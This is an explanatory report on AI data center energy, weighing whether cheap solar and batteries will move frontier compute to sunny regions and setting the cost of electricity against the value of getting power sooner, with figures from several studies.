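# Will cheap solar power change where frontier AI computing is built and who controls it?

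## How AI data centers get their power, and what is in dispute

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of specialized chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. A single data center housing these clusters can now draw as much electricity as a city, and in many places developers wait years for a grid connection of that size. Solar panels and batteries have become cheap enough to supply power through most days and nights in very sunny regions. Energy analysts and foreign policy scholars disagree about whether cheap solar power will change where the largest data centers are built, and about who would gain or lose influence if it did.

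### What the buildings contain

The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One common model from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. It draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 190 to 230 kilowatts for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. The rest of the site powers and cools the racks. Transformers and converters step the voltage down, pipes carry liquid coolant to the chips, batteries cover brief interruptions, and diesel generators usually cover longer ones.

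Developers describe sites by their power draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts on average, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At that rate, 100 MW equals the average use of about 83,000 homes, and 1 GW equals that of about 830,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses the round figure of a million homes for 1 GW.

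The number of chips a site can run on a given amount of power depends on the chip generation. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, calculate that a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs needs a power system of about 131 MW, including cooling. At that rate, 100 MW can run roughly 76,000 H100s and 1 GW about 760,000. Newer chips do more work but draw more power each. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 MW. They describe 100 MW as large but no longer enough to train a frontier model.

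### Why the load hardly varies

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs on one job for weeks or months, and Newkirk and colleagues put each computer's average power draw during that time at 70 to 80% of its rated maximum. Demand is flat from hour to hour. Inference demand rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity, and operators of inference-only sites will probably run them at lower average utilization to keep responses fast, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

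Mixed fleets' power demand is steadier than their traffic. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published 185 days of usage records for 155,410 GPUs doing both kinds of work. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) estimated the fleet's hourly power demand from these records, which contain no meter readings. Estimated demand averaged about 56 MW, and the gap between the highest and lowest hour of a day averaged only 6% of that. The load factor, average demand divided by peak demand, was 0.82, and it would have been higher if the fleet had not grown by 39% over the period. Demand is steady partly because a GPU still draws a good deal of power while waiting for work or generating text at low utilization.

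The cost of hardware is another reason to keep data centers running around the clock. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for the computing hardware, and an owner loses money whenever that hardware sits idle. Operators also can't shed much load on demand. Li found that pausing every low-priority job in the Alibaba fleet would have cut total demand by about 6% on average. A data center that slowed down at sunset would therefore have to interrupt work its owner considers urgent.

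From second to second, however, power demand is much less steady. GPUs on one training job pause together to exchange results, and Mughees and colleagues describe site demand falling from nearly full toward 20 to 25% within seconds and recovering as fast. Whatever its power source, such a site needs something that responds quickly, usually a battery, to absorb the swings, and a solar-powered site would have large batteries anyway.

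### Distance and heat

A company can train a model wherever it finds power, because no user is waiting for a response during training. It can also train a model across several sites linked by fiber-optic cable. Ostrovsky expects companies to do this if one site cannot get enough power.

Most language-model inference can be remote as well. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from a data center in Texas takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 kilometers to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo. The model needs around 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so the delay from distance is negligible. That delay does matter for AI that steers vehicles or generates video games as people play, and the IEA (the International Energy Agency, which advises governments) adds robots and industrial controls to the list. Distance matters even less for agents, AI systems that carry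 out long tasks on their own, because often nobody is watching for the reply. The IEA also judges that inference already uses more energy than training, so if inference had to stay near cities, cheap power in a distant desert would matter for only the smaller part of the load.

Climate does affect the bill. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy that the whole facility uses divided by the energy that its computing equipment uses:

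$$\text{PUE} = \frac{E_{\text{facility}}}{E_{\text{IT}}}$$

The share of a data center's energy that goes to cooling and electrical losses outside the computers is 1 − 1/PUE. The best large sites reach a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, according to the IEA, so this overhead takes 9 to 17% of their energy. The industry average in 2026 was 1.52, according to the survey in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). A 1 GW connection leaves about 830 MW for computers at a PUE of 1.2 and 660 MW at 1.52. Sites in cold places can use outside air for cooling for much of the year, which gives them a slight advantage over sites in hot deserts. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the efficiency loss from a worse climate costs a 100 MW American site $60 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion.

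### Ways to get the power

AI data centers usually get their power through a grid connection. A developer applies, joins the interconnection queue (the line of power plants and large users waiting for permission to connect), and waits while the grid operator studies whether the local network can carry the load and what upgrades it needs. The upgrades often take the longest. Li cites about two years to prepare a large campus and five to ten years to build the substations and transmission lines it needs. The industry uses the term "time to power" for the whole wait, from a project's approval until its chips are powered and running.

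Developers who will not wait can generate power on-site, or "behind the meter," with or without a grid connection. Sites without one are called off-grid. Natural gas is the most popular fuel because it is fairly cheap and a gas plant can run all day. The IEA, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's power demand. Turbines are also scarce, and Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new ones. They assume that a whole project using solar panels and batteries takes two years.

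Many sites combine these power sources. Abilene was to start on its own gas plant and add a grid connection as it grew. A solar site can keep gas or diesel generators for bad weather, or draw on the grid for the hours its batteries cannot cover. Some solar projects that companies announce alongside data centers supply them with no power, so a count of solar-powered AI should exclude them. One example is Microsoft's planned 250 MW solar project for its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI explains that the project's output would go elsewhere, matching the site's gas power only on paper.

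### One day and one night on solar power

A data center that draws a constant 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity over 24 hours. According to *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy research organization Ember, 5 GW of solar panels and a 17 GWh battery would meet this demand on an average day in Las Vegas.

A panel's rating is its output in full sun. To yield 24 GWh in a day, 5 GW of panels must produce the equivalent of 4.8 hours at full rating, slightly less than they produce on an average day in Las Vegas. Around noon they produce several times what the data center uses, and the surplus charges the battery. From late afternoon until the next morning the battery supplies all the power, and 17 GWh is enough for 17 hours. Winter nights in the middle latitudes last about 15 hours, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can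 now run close to 24/365*, and the sun is too low to help much for about an hour before sunset and after sunrise.

On a cloudy day with half the usual sunlight, the panels make 12 GWh, which leaves the site 12 GWh short. A second battery would not help for long, because on an ordinary day the panels produce barely enough for the load and have nothing left to charge it. The site needs extra panels, which on most days produce electricity that nobody uses. Ember calculates that 6 GW of panels with the same battery would provide 97% of a constant supply over a year in Las Vegas, 99% in Muscat, and 62% in cloudy Birmingham. The missing 3% in Las Vegas equals about eleven days of full demand.

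How much solar equipment a site needs depends on its long cloudy spells. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that receives nearly the same sunlight in a year. They found that powering a data center with solar would cost almost three times as much at the foggy site because its worst five days are much darker. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt they assume, 6 GW of panels would also need about 25,000 acres (100 square kilometers) of land, nearly thirty times the area of the Abilene site.

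The Al Dhafra project, already under construction in the United Arab Emirates, will combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW, according to *24/7 renewables*, a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026).

### What the price of power leaves out

Analysts usually compare power sources by levelized cost of electricity (LCOE), which is all the discounted lifetime costs of a source divided by its discounted lifetime output:

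$$\text{LCOE} = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{n} C_t/(1+r)^t}{\sum_{t=0}^{n} E_t/(1+r)^t}$$

Here *C* is what the owner spends in year *t*, *E* is the electricity delivered in that year, *n* is the last year of the project and *r* is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return that lenders and investors require. Solar owners pay nearly everything at the start, so the result for solar depends heavily on *r*, while for a gas plant the price of fuel matters most.

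The formula treats a megawatt-hour at noon as equal to one at midnight, but a data center needs firm power, meaning power available at a stated level in a stated share of hours, such as 99%. Dardour and colleagues found that in Las Vegas, plain solar power costs about $43 per megawatt-hour, while a steady supply at 95% reliability costs about $113. Using batteries alone became prohibitively expensive there above about 86% reliability, and adding spare panels made higher levels less expensive to reach. Wind turbines, which often run at night, and backup generators can also fill gaps.

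Percentages from different studies do not always measure the same thing. Dardour and colleagues count the share of a year's energy demand that the system meets, while Newkirk and colleagues count the share of hours in which it meets the full load. An hour at 90% power would count as 90% of that hour's demand in the first measure but as a failure in the second. LCOE also leaves out how long a source takes to start delivering power, so a cheap source that arrives three years late is less attractive to a company with chips on order than its LCOE suggests.

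### Location and control

This report asks where AI data centers will be built and who will control them, meaning who can switch them off, delay them, tax them or decide who uses them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues connect the two questions by arguing that the countries that host the buildout will shape who controls AI. That claim needs evidence, because several parties can each have some control over the same data center.

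If an American company built an off-grid solar data center in Oman with Nvidia chips and Chinese panels and batteries, the company and three governments would each have some leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's behavior by threatening to delay, withhold or raise the price of something it needs. The company would decide which models run there and for whom. Oman could tax the site or close it. The United States could refuse export licenses for the next generation of chips, and China could withhold replacement batteries, which Newkirk and colleagues expect a solar site to need once, after thirteen years. These threats would take effect at very different speeds. If the site ran on pipeline gas instead, the gas supplier could shut it down within hours unless the site had stored fuel or another source of power.

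The main positions in the dispute concern where AI data centers will be built, who will control them, or both. Ember and other solar optimists hold that cheap panels and batteries will let energy-hungry industries, including data centers, grow on sunny land far from any strong grid. Phillips-Robins et al. and Newkirk et al. argue that developers care far more about how soon they get power than about what it costs. Some expect petrostates, which depend on exporting oil or gas, to lose influence to electrostates, whose strength comes from electricity and the equipment that makes and stores it, and above all to China. Others expect the oil and gas states to keep their influence by using their fuel, capital and quick permits to build data centers of their own. Some think on-site power will let AI companies avoid grid operators' connection queues, while others reply that most data centers will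 still want a grid connection. Still others hold that control depends on the chips and the companies that own them, wherever the electricity comes from.

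## The case that cheap solar will move AI to sunny land

In December 2024 the white paper *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, by Kyle Baranko, Duncan Campbell and three other researchers, proposed that AI companies build data centers in the American Southwest and run them mostly on solar power, without a grid connection. According to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), the researchers from Paces searched for suitable land, those from Scale Microgrids calculated the cost of power, and those from the payments company Stripe conceived the project and helped with the modeling and writing.

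### Solar panels with gas generators in reserve

Their design is a microgrid, a small power system that serves one site, with gas generators that start when the solar-charged batteries run low. The team modeled thousands of combinations. In one that they recommend, solar panels and batteries supply 90% of the energy the data center uses over its lifetime, and in another, 44%.

*Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, a white paper in North American Clean Energy, estimates that power from the 90% solar design would cost $23 per megawatt-hour more than power from off-grid gas alone, or about $200 million a year more for a data center drawing a constant 1 GW. The authors expect large technology companies to accept the premium because it equals around $50 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, close to what those companies already pay for carbon offsets. The 44% solar design costs almost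 the same as gas alone and shields the owner from part of any rise in fuel prices. On cost alone, the white paper favors this design, which still gets more than half its energy from gas.

Even the 90% design needs nearly as much generating capacity as a site running entirely on gas, because after several dark days the batteries are empty and the generators have to power the whole data center through the night. It would burn roughly a tenth as much gas, but it would still need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries. Baranko and colleagues searched only for land near gas pipelines, though they add that with diesel generators "you can build almost anywhere with good sun." They also suggest that AI training might tolerate enough interruptions for a site to have no generators.

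The white paper's search found room for more than 1,200 GW of data centers. The white paper cites forecasts of 30 to 300 GW for total AI power demand in 2030 and attributes about half of that to training, so even the highest forecast for training would fill only an eighth of the land. About 95% of the parcels are private, which spares developers the slower approvals that public land requires. Each site would still need a lot of land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) reproduces the white paper's picture of a 500 MW site, where the panels cover 19.7 square miles, a little less than the area of Manhattan, and the batteries and gas generators together take up 0.16 square miles. At that density, 1,200 GW would cover about 47,000 square miles, roughly the area of Pennsylvania.

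Baranko and colleagues limited their case to training because they thought inference had to stay close to users. They were probably too cautious. According to Epoch AI's figures, distance adds negligible delay to most language-model answers, so a large part of inference could move to the desert too.

Speed is a large part of the appeal. The white paper estimates that permitting and construction would take about two years in total, and its authors later wrote that a well-planned project could be running in 12 to 18 months. They allow at least three years for a new gas plant and five or more for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues took their two-year assumption from this white paper and confirmed it with industry experts. But nobody had built a large microgrid of this kind when the white paper's authors made their estimates, and they expected the first one to have trouble raising money,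 so it could easily take longer than two years.

### Solar and batteries alone

Casey Handmer, a former employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, would leave out the gas. Handmer founded Terraform Industries, which aims to make synthetic fuel with solar power. In *China is killing the US on energy*, an August 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Handmer predicted that solar would supply a major part of the hundreds of gigawatts AI may need over the next decade.

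In 2024, Handmer estimated that a data center costs around $50 per watt to build and equip, while a solar and battery plant able to run it day and night costs less than $4 per watt. Because the chips cost so much more than their power supply, it pays to keep adding panels and batteries until the next one costs more than the extra hours of computing are worth. Handmer calculated that by 2028 a developer could buy twice the necessary solar and battery capacity for about $4 per watt, which could keep the chips running more than 99.9% of the time. In this design, surplus panels replace the gas backup used by Baranko and colleagues.

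Prices should also keep falling as factories make more. Economists describe this with a learning rate *L*, the share by which the price drops each time total production doubles. After *n* doublings, a product that started at price $c_0$ costs

$$c_n = c_0\,(1-L)^n$$

Handmer put the learning rate at 44% for solar panels and 23% for batteries. At those rates, two more doublings of cumulative production would cut panel prices by 69% and battery prices by 41%. Since batteries get cheaper more slowly, they would make up a growing share of the cost of power at night.

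Land would not be an obstacle either. Handmer's 1 GW site covers 20,000 acres and costs $60 billion including the chips, or $3 million an acre. A developer who set aside 3% of the budget for land could offer about $90,000 an acre, far more than good farmland costs.

In January 2026 Handmer and Matt Weickert argued that solar and batteries alone can grow past the limits of gas turbine manufacturing. This is attractive because buyers wait a long time for turbines, but it would require an enormous amount of solar equipment. Reinhardt expects AI data centers to need 100 GW of new power by 2030. Supplying all of it at the ratios Ember calculated for Las Vegas would take about 600 GW of panels and 1,700 GWh of batteries, and would still leave 3% of the year's demand unmet. AI companies would depend less on a few turbine makers and much more on panel and battery factories.

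Vernon's *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* reaches a conclusion between Handmer's and the white paper's. Vernon found in April 2024 that in the cheapest mix, generators usually supply just 1% of the year's electricity. At that level, a data center in San Antonio needs 62% more solar panels than the same one in Yuma, Arizona, one of the sunniest cities in the United States. Vernon estimated that a system for a 100 MW site in Yuma would cost around $7,000 per kilowatt, or $700 million, after a federal tax credit. That is nearly twice Handmer's figure, and Vernon called the estimate conservative, but it would add only about 14% to the $50 per watt that Handmer allows for the data center. Vernon recommended the system to a narrower group, companies that need independent power in under two years and have made climate commitments that rule out gas.

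### Getting someone to try it

Reinhardt's paper is mostly about why data center operators had not adopted the idea. Reinhardt helped lead development of the Cray T3E, a 1990s supercomputer, and now works at XFR, which develops off-grid power for AI. The T3E and its successors replaced a few specialized processors with many mass-market ones and used software to make up for the cheaper parts' weaknesses. Reinhardt thinks panels and batteries can displace the central power plant in the same way. The paper uses the white paper's mix of 90% solar and 10% gas and calls the approach "offgrid AI", although Reinhardt expects many sites to connect to the grid later, when they reach the front of the queue.

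As of August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center that worked this way. Sites that operators described as fully renewable drew on the grid and counted power generated elsewhere. Operators are used to buying steady power from a utility, and Reinhardt expects them to demand "ironclad evidence" before they rely on a variable source. That evidence will be hard to produce because a 500 MW site would have about 5 million panels, and the software to coordinate that much equipment did not yet exist. Building and equipping the site would also cost $25 billion to $30 billion, which is too much for a test.

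Reinhardt therefore proposes starting small. A developer might first connect cryptocurrency mining machines in place of AI chips, then run a 1 MW data center for several months, and then run it again while deliberately causing equipment failures and large swings in demand. The same trials would follow at 10 MW and 100 MW. This program is sensible, but if each stage took six months, the trials alone would last about as long as the wait for a gas plant.

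Keeping voltage and frequency stable is one of the harder problems for an off-grid solar data center. On a normal grid, large spinning generators set both, and most solar equipment follows them. An off-grid site needs grid-forming batteries, whose electronics set the voltage and frequency themselves. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a simulated 300 MW AI data center that ran on solar power and these batteries while voltage and frequency stayed within tight limits. The result supports the view that such a site can be electrically stable, but it doesn't show how often the equipment would break down in a real desert.

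### Renewables pull

In *The renewables pull effect*, the energy economists Samadi, Fischer and Lechtenböhmer (2023) reasoned more generally that as factories switch from fossil fuels to renewable power, the industries that use the most energy will move to regions where that power is cheap, which could include sunny ones. A country with little fuel of its own could still make steel because ships and pipelines can carry coal, oil and gas across the world fairly cheaply. Electricity and hydrogen cost much more to move over long distances.

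Verpoort, Gast and colleagues, in *Impact of global heterogeneity of renewable-energy supply on heavy industrial production*, turned the idea into a calculation:

$$\text{relocation savings} = \text{energy-cost savings} - \text{transport penalty} - \text{financing penalty}$$

The transport penalty is the cost of shipping goods from the new location, and the financing penalty reflects the higher returns that investors demand in many sunny countries. The team applied the formula to steel, the fertilizer urea, and ethylene, a raw material for plastics. They assumed that producers of all three would use hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The table gives the savings from moving the whole production chain, as a share of production cost.

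| Difference in electricity price | Steel | Urea | Ethylene |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 per MWh | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| €40 per MWh | 18% | 32% | 38% |
| €70 per MWh | 32% | 55% | 60% |

Differences in the cost of generating renewable power account for only about €20. To reach the larger gaps, Verpoort and colleagues add other obstacles in places with poor renewable resources, such as grid costs and limits on how fast new plants can be built. They also found that at a €40 gap, shipping hydrogen to existing factories saves only 1 to 2%, because transport costs so much. Importing half-finished materials such as reduced iron, ammonia or methanol captures most of the benefit.

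The wider evidence for renewables pull comes almost entirely from models. Samadi, Fischer and colleagues reviewed 81 studies in *Synthesising Current Knowledge on the Renewables Pull* (2025) and concluded that the effect could be significant, but that in several studies it depends on financing costs and government policy. The model in *Decarbonization without deindustrialization in future pathways for European industry* (2025) concentrates production in places such as Spain when European industry can move freely, but it leaves out the cost of moving. Verpoort and colleagues think that nearness to customers, skilled labor and similar advantages will slow relocation without preventing it, but in 2023 Samadi and colleagues left open how much such factors matter.

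AI fits the theory very well in one respect, because sending its output through fiber-optic cable costs almost nothing. It fits less well on energy savings. IW Köln's *Conceptualisation of the potential renewables pull effect* predicts that the pull will mainly affect very energy-intensive basic materials such as steel and chemicals, and electricity is a much smaller part of the cost of AI. Electricity that is €40 per megawatt-hour cheaper would save a 1 GW data center about €350 million a year, while Epoch AI estimates that its servers alone cost $44 billion.

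The higher cost of financing could then determine whether the move saves money. Verpoort and colleagues raise the cost of capital from 5% to 8% when a factory moves, and this hardly affects their results. But on $44 billion of servers, three extra percentage points would add $1.3 billion in the first year, several times the energy savings. If the chips' owner could borrow at home on the usual terms, and only the solar plant paid the higher rate, the penalty would be $120 million to $210 million a year at Handmer's and Vernon's prices, and the move would still save money. Renewables pull on AI is therefore more plausible within the United States, or toward rich sunny countries, than toward poor ones, unless a large technology company pays for the chips itself.

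Verpoort and colleagues compare clean production in one region with clean production in another, because they assume that climate policy will push fossil fuels out. In most places, AI companies aren't required to use clean power and can burn gas. The theory applies to them only if they or their governments insist on clean power, or if solar is cheaper than gas or quicker to bring online. Speed may be the more likely reason to choose solar, since a company could move to the desert to get power sooner even if the electricity there were no cheaper.

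### The argument in steps

With these conditions included, the case runs as follows:

1. Companies can run most AI training and inference far from users.
2. Sunny regions have enough land that developers can buy and build on quickly.
3. Solar panels and batteries, with little or no gas, can power a data center as reliably as its owner needs.
4. A solar site can start running sooner than a gas-powered or grid-connected site of the same size.
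5. Factories can supply panels and batteries at the scale AI needs, after gas turbines have run short.
6. The earlier start is worth more than any extra cost of solar power.
7. Sunny places keep a large advantage over cloudier ones in cost or speed.
8. Financing, security, taxes, export rules and other local conditions do not cancel that advantage.
9. Therefore, developers will build a growing share of the largest AI data centers on sunny land.

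Without the seventh premise, the others would show only that AI will use a lot of solar power, possibly near existing data centers. Cheaper equipment could even reduce the desert's advantage. San Antonio needs 62% more panels than Yuma at any price, but if the price of panels halves, so does the cost of the extra ones. A developer might then prefer San Antonio for its workers or its fiber connections. The eighth premise matters more the farther a company moves. A company that picks West Texas over Virginia stays under the same federal government and can use the same lenders, while one that picks Oman or Chile may have to negotiate over chip exports, taxes, and much else.

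### Data centers in orbit

Some companies have extended the argument to space, where a satellite in a suitable orbit gets almost continuous sunlight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) adds that such satellites would avoid permitting delays and opposition from environmental groups. In October 2025 Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Musk calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, would add 100 GW annually. In February 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission for permission to put up to a million data center satellites in orbit. Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, has applied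 for 51,600, and Google has proposed launching satellites with AI chips as early as 2027, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Handmer doubted in 2024 that space could ever be cheaper than spare land on Earth. Handmer roughly estimated that a satellite to carry the chips would cost $10 per watt and its launch another $30, about ten times the price of a solar and battery plant on the ground, although SpaceX's Starship rocket could substantially reduce the launch cost.

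## The case that speed matters more than cheap energy

A data center developer may have to choose between a site with cheaper electricity and one that can get electricity sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the dollar value of these advantages in a financial model published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2026. They estimate that a one-year delay costs an American AI data center more than a doubling of its electricity price would. If they are right, solar power's low price will attract few data centers, though many could still choose it because it is quick to build.

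### How the model works

The model describes an imaginary 100 MW data center, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips, that a large technology company builds on empty land and pays for with its own cash. Phillips-Robins and colleagues place it in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. In each they calculate its life cycle value, which is the discounted profit from twelve years of operation plus an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward:

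$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{R_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{8\,\bar{E}}{(1+r)^T}$$

Here *R* is revenue, *C* is all spending and taxes, *Ē* is average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, *T* is the final year of operation, and *r* is the discount rate, about 6% after inflation. For the American site, *V* is roughly $10 billion.

Revenue depends on an assumed rent of $10 per chip per hour, slightly below the lowest on-demand price for a GB200 in May 2026, which the chips earn 70% of the time. The site takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which implies about 39,000 chips. Rents then fall each year as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. Revenue is the same in every country, so the countries differ only in costs, taxes and time.

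To estimate time to power, Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged two cases. In one, the data center waits for a grid connection, and in the other it runs on small gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready. For the United States, they started from 20 large projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have grown, which gives an average of 24 months. Their estimates for other countries are about 22 months for the UAE, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

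### What a year is worth

The table shows how much value the American site loses when one assumption changes. The rows on turbines and natural gas apply only to the case with on-site power.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
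| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% server tariff, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Turbine price doubles | $168 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |
| Natural gas price doubles | $20 million |

Losses rise linearly with the electricity price, so free electricity should add about as much value as doubling the price removes, $441 million. A developer would therefore do better to pay the normal price now than to wait a year for free power. A hot climate reduces value by about as much as a one-month delay, so opening a desert site two months earlier would more than make up for the heat.

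The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a developer should pay for power that lets it start sooner. In the model, American grid power costs $75 per megawatt-hour (7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour). A developer could justify paying up to about $167 per megawatt-hour to start a year sooner, or about $105 to start three months sooner. Dardour and colleagues estimated that a steady solar supply in Las Vegas, at 95% reliability, would cost $113. At that price, solar would be worth buying if it arrived about four months before the alternative, excluding the cost of backup for the remaining 5%.

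In the baseline ranking, which leaves out the 2026 Iran war, the UAE comes first, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. Germany comes last. Two of the top four are cold northern countries, so the ranking barely tracks how sunny a country is. But it changes easily. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that one extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, while saving a year would lift India from fifth to second.

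The UAE's lead is small, at 3.5% of the American site's value, and speed accounts for only part of it. American projects take two months longer but would have to finish nine months sooner to overtake the UAE, so taxes or other costs probably explain much of the gap. The UAE's timeline also depends largely on a forecast for one unfinished project, OpenAI's Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-high confidence in their American timeline but only moderate-to-low confidence in the others.

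People who make this case attribute differences in speed mainly to regulation. Texas, for example, approved ten gas turbines for the Abilene site eleven days after the operator applied. If permits matter this much, a cloudy state that issues them quickly could easily attract more data centers than a sunny one that issues them slowly.

### Why electricity weighs so little

Most of the money goes into chips, which cost about the same everywhere. Computing equipment is about 80% of an AI data center's capital cost in a Bank of America estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and about 70% in their own model. Recent loans show similar proportions. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for just over 1 GW of Google chips that the AI developer Anthropic will lease. They also lent about $15.2 billion for buildings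 that can hold 1.43 GW of computers, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Cheap land and labor reduce only the smaller part of the total cost. India has much lower construction costs than the United States but still ranks below it because its projects take longer.

Electricity is also a small part of the yearly cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical large American AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment each year, including a share of the price of the chips and buildings. Its assumptions are a PUE of 1.14, 71% utilization and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which give a yearly power bill for one megawatt of

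$$1{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 1.14 \times 0.71 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times \$0.0834 \approx \$590{,}000$$

That is about 7% of the total. The share would be lower if the chips wore out sooner, because the owner would have to recover their price over fewer years.

Electricity is a similarly small share of what an older chip earns. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year in the United States, while it can rent for more than $15,000. The article adds that a 10 to 20% rise in total costs could still stop some projects, especially at smaller cloud companies with weak finances. If electricity is 7% of costs, its price would have to rise by roughly 140 to 290% to raise total costs that much.

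Companies' purchases suggest they value speed about as highly as the model implies. AI developers are buying small gas turbines derived from jet engines, which in a handful of American examples cost over 50% more than the larger, more efficient plants that utilities usually prefer. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), small turbines can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for the larger plants. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also treats speed to power as the central principle for understanding how data centers obtain electricity.

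Rental prices give a more direct measure of what speed is worth. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) uses about $12 million per megawatt per year as a conservative rent for new Nvidia chips. It forecasts that SpaceX, which also builds AI data centers, will charge $30 million to $50 million because it can deliver large clusters within three to five months. The premium would be at least $18 million, about thirty times the yearly power bill in Epoch AI's estimate. Some of the premium pays for flexibility, since SpaceX's customers can cancel at 90 days' notice, but even if only a third of it pays for speed, that third would be about ten times the power bill.

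AI developers can afford such rents because they earn far more from the chips than the chips' owners do. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic can each make over $100 million per megawatt per year by selling access to their models. Electricity would cost less than 1% of that revenue.

### If chip rents fell by half

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions "necessarily tentative" and advise readers to trust the trends more than any single figure. Revenue is the least certain input, and the results depend heavily on it. In the model, 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the data center's value, because most costs stay the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also note that power costs matter more when data centers are less profitable, but they don't report how much more.

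A rough calculation is possible because a delay in the model mostly pushes the same profits into the future. At a 6% discount rate, moving everything back by one year reduces the value by

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.06} \approx 5.7\%$$

This is close to the model's own result of 5.4%. The cost of a delay should therefore shrink along with the value of the data center, while the electricity bill stays the same. If the relation between revenue and value continued in a straight line, halving revenue would remove 85% of the value, with these results:

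| | Rent of $10 an hour | Rent of $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle value | $10 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| Cost of a one-year delay | $543 million | about $80 million |
| Cost of doubled electricity prices | $441 million | about $440 million |
| Electricity as a share of revenue | under 5% | under 10% |

At the lower rent, doubled electricity prices would cost more than five times as much as a year's delay. The two costs would be about equal if rents fell by 11%. This straight-line estimate probably exaggerates the effect of a large fall, since Nvidia could cut chip prices and owners could keep their chips longer. But electricity would still matter more at lower revenue without the straight-line assumption. With Epoch AI's cost figures, if revenue per megawatt fell from $24 million to $12 million, yearly profit would fall from $15.5 million to $3.5 million. Doubling the power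 bill would then take 17% of the profit instead of 4%.

The starting revenue in the Carnegie model is about $24 million per megawatt per year, twice the ordinary rent that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use. The gap narrows over time because the model's rents fall as the chips age. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* also finds a lower price, a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of chips in November 2026. Many owners of new chips therefore earn much less than $10 an hour, but $10 could still be right for the GB200, because the median includes cheaper products.

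So far, however, rents for new chips have been rising. Sarı's median for the same group was only $2.12 in October 2024. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Before late 2025, most observers had expected rents for the older H100 to drop considerably as newer chips arrived.

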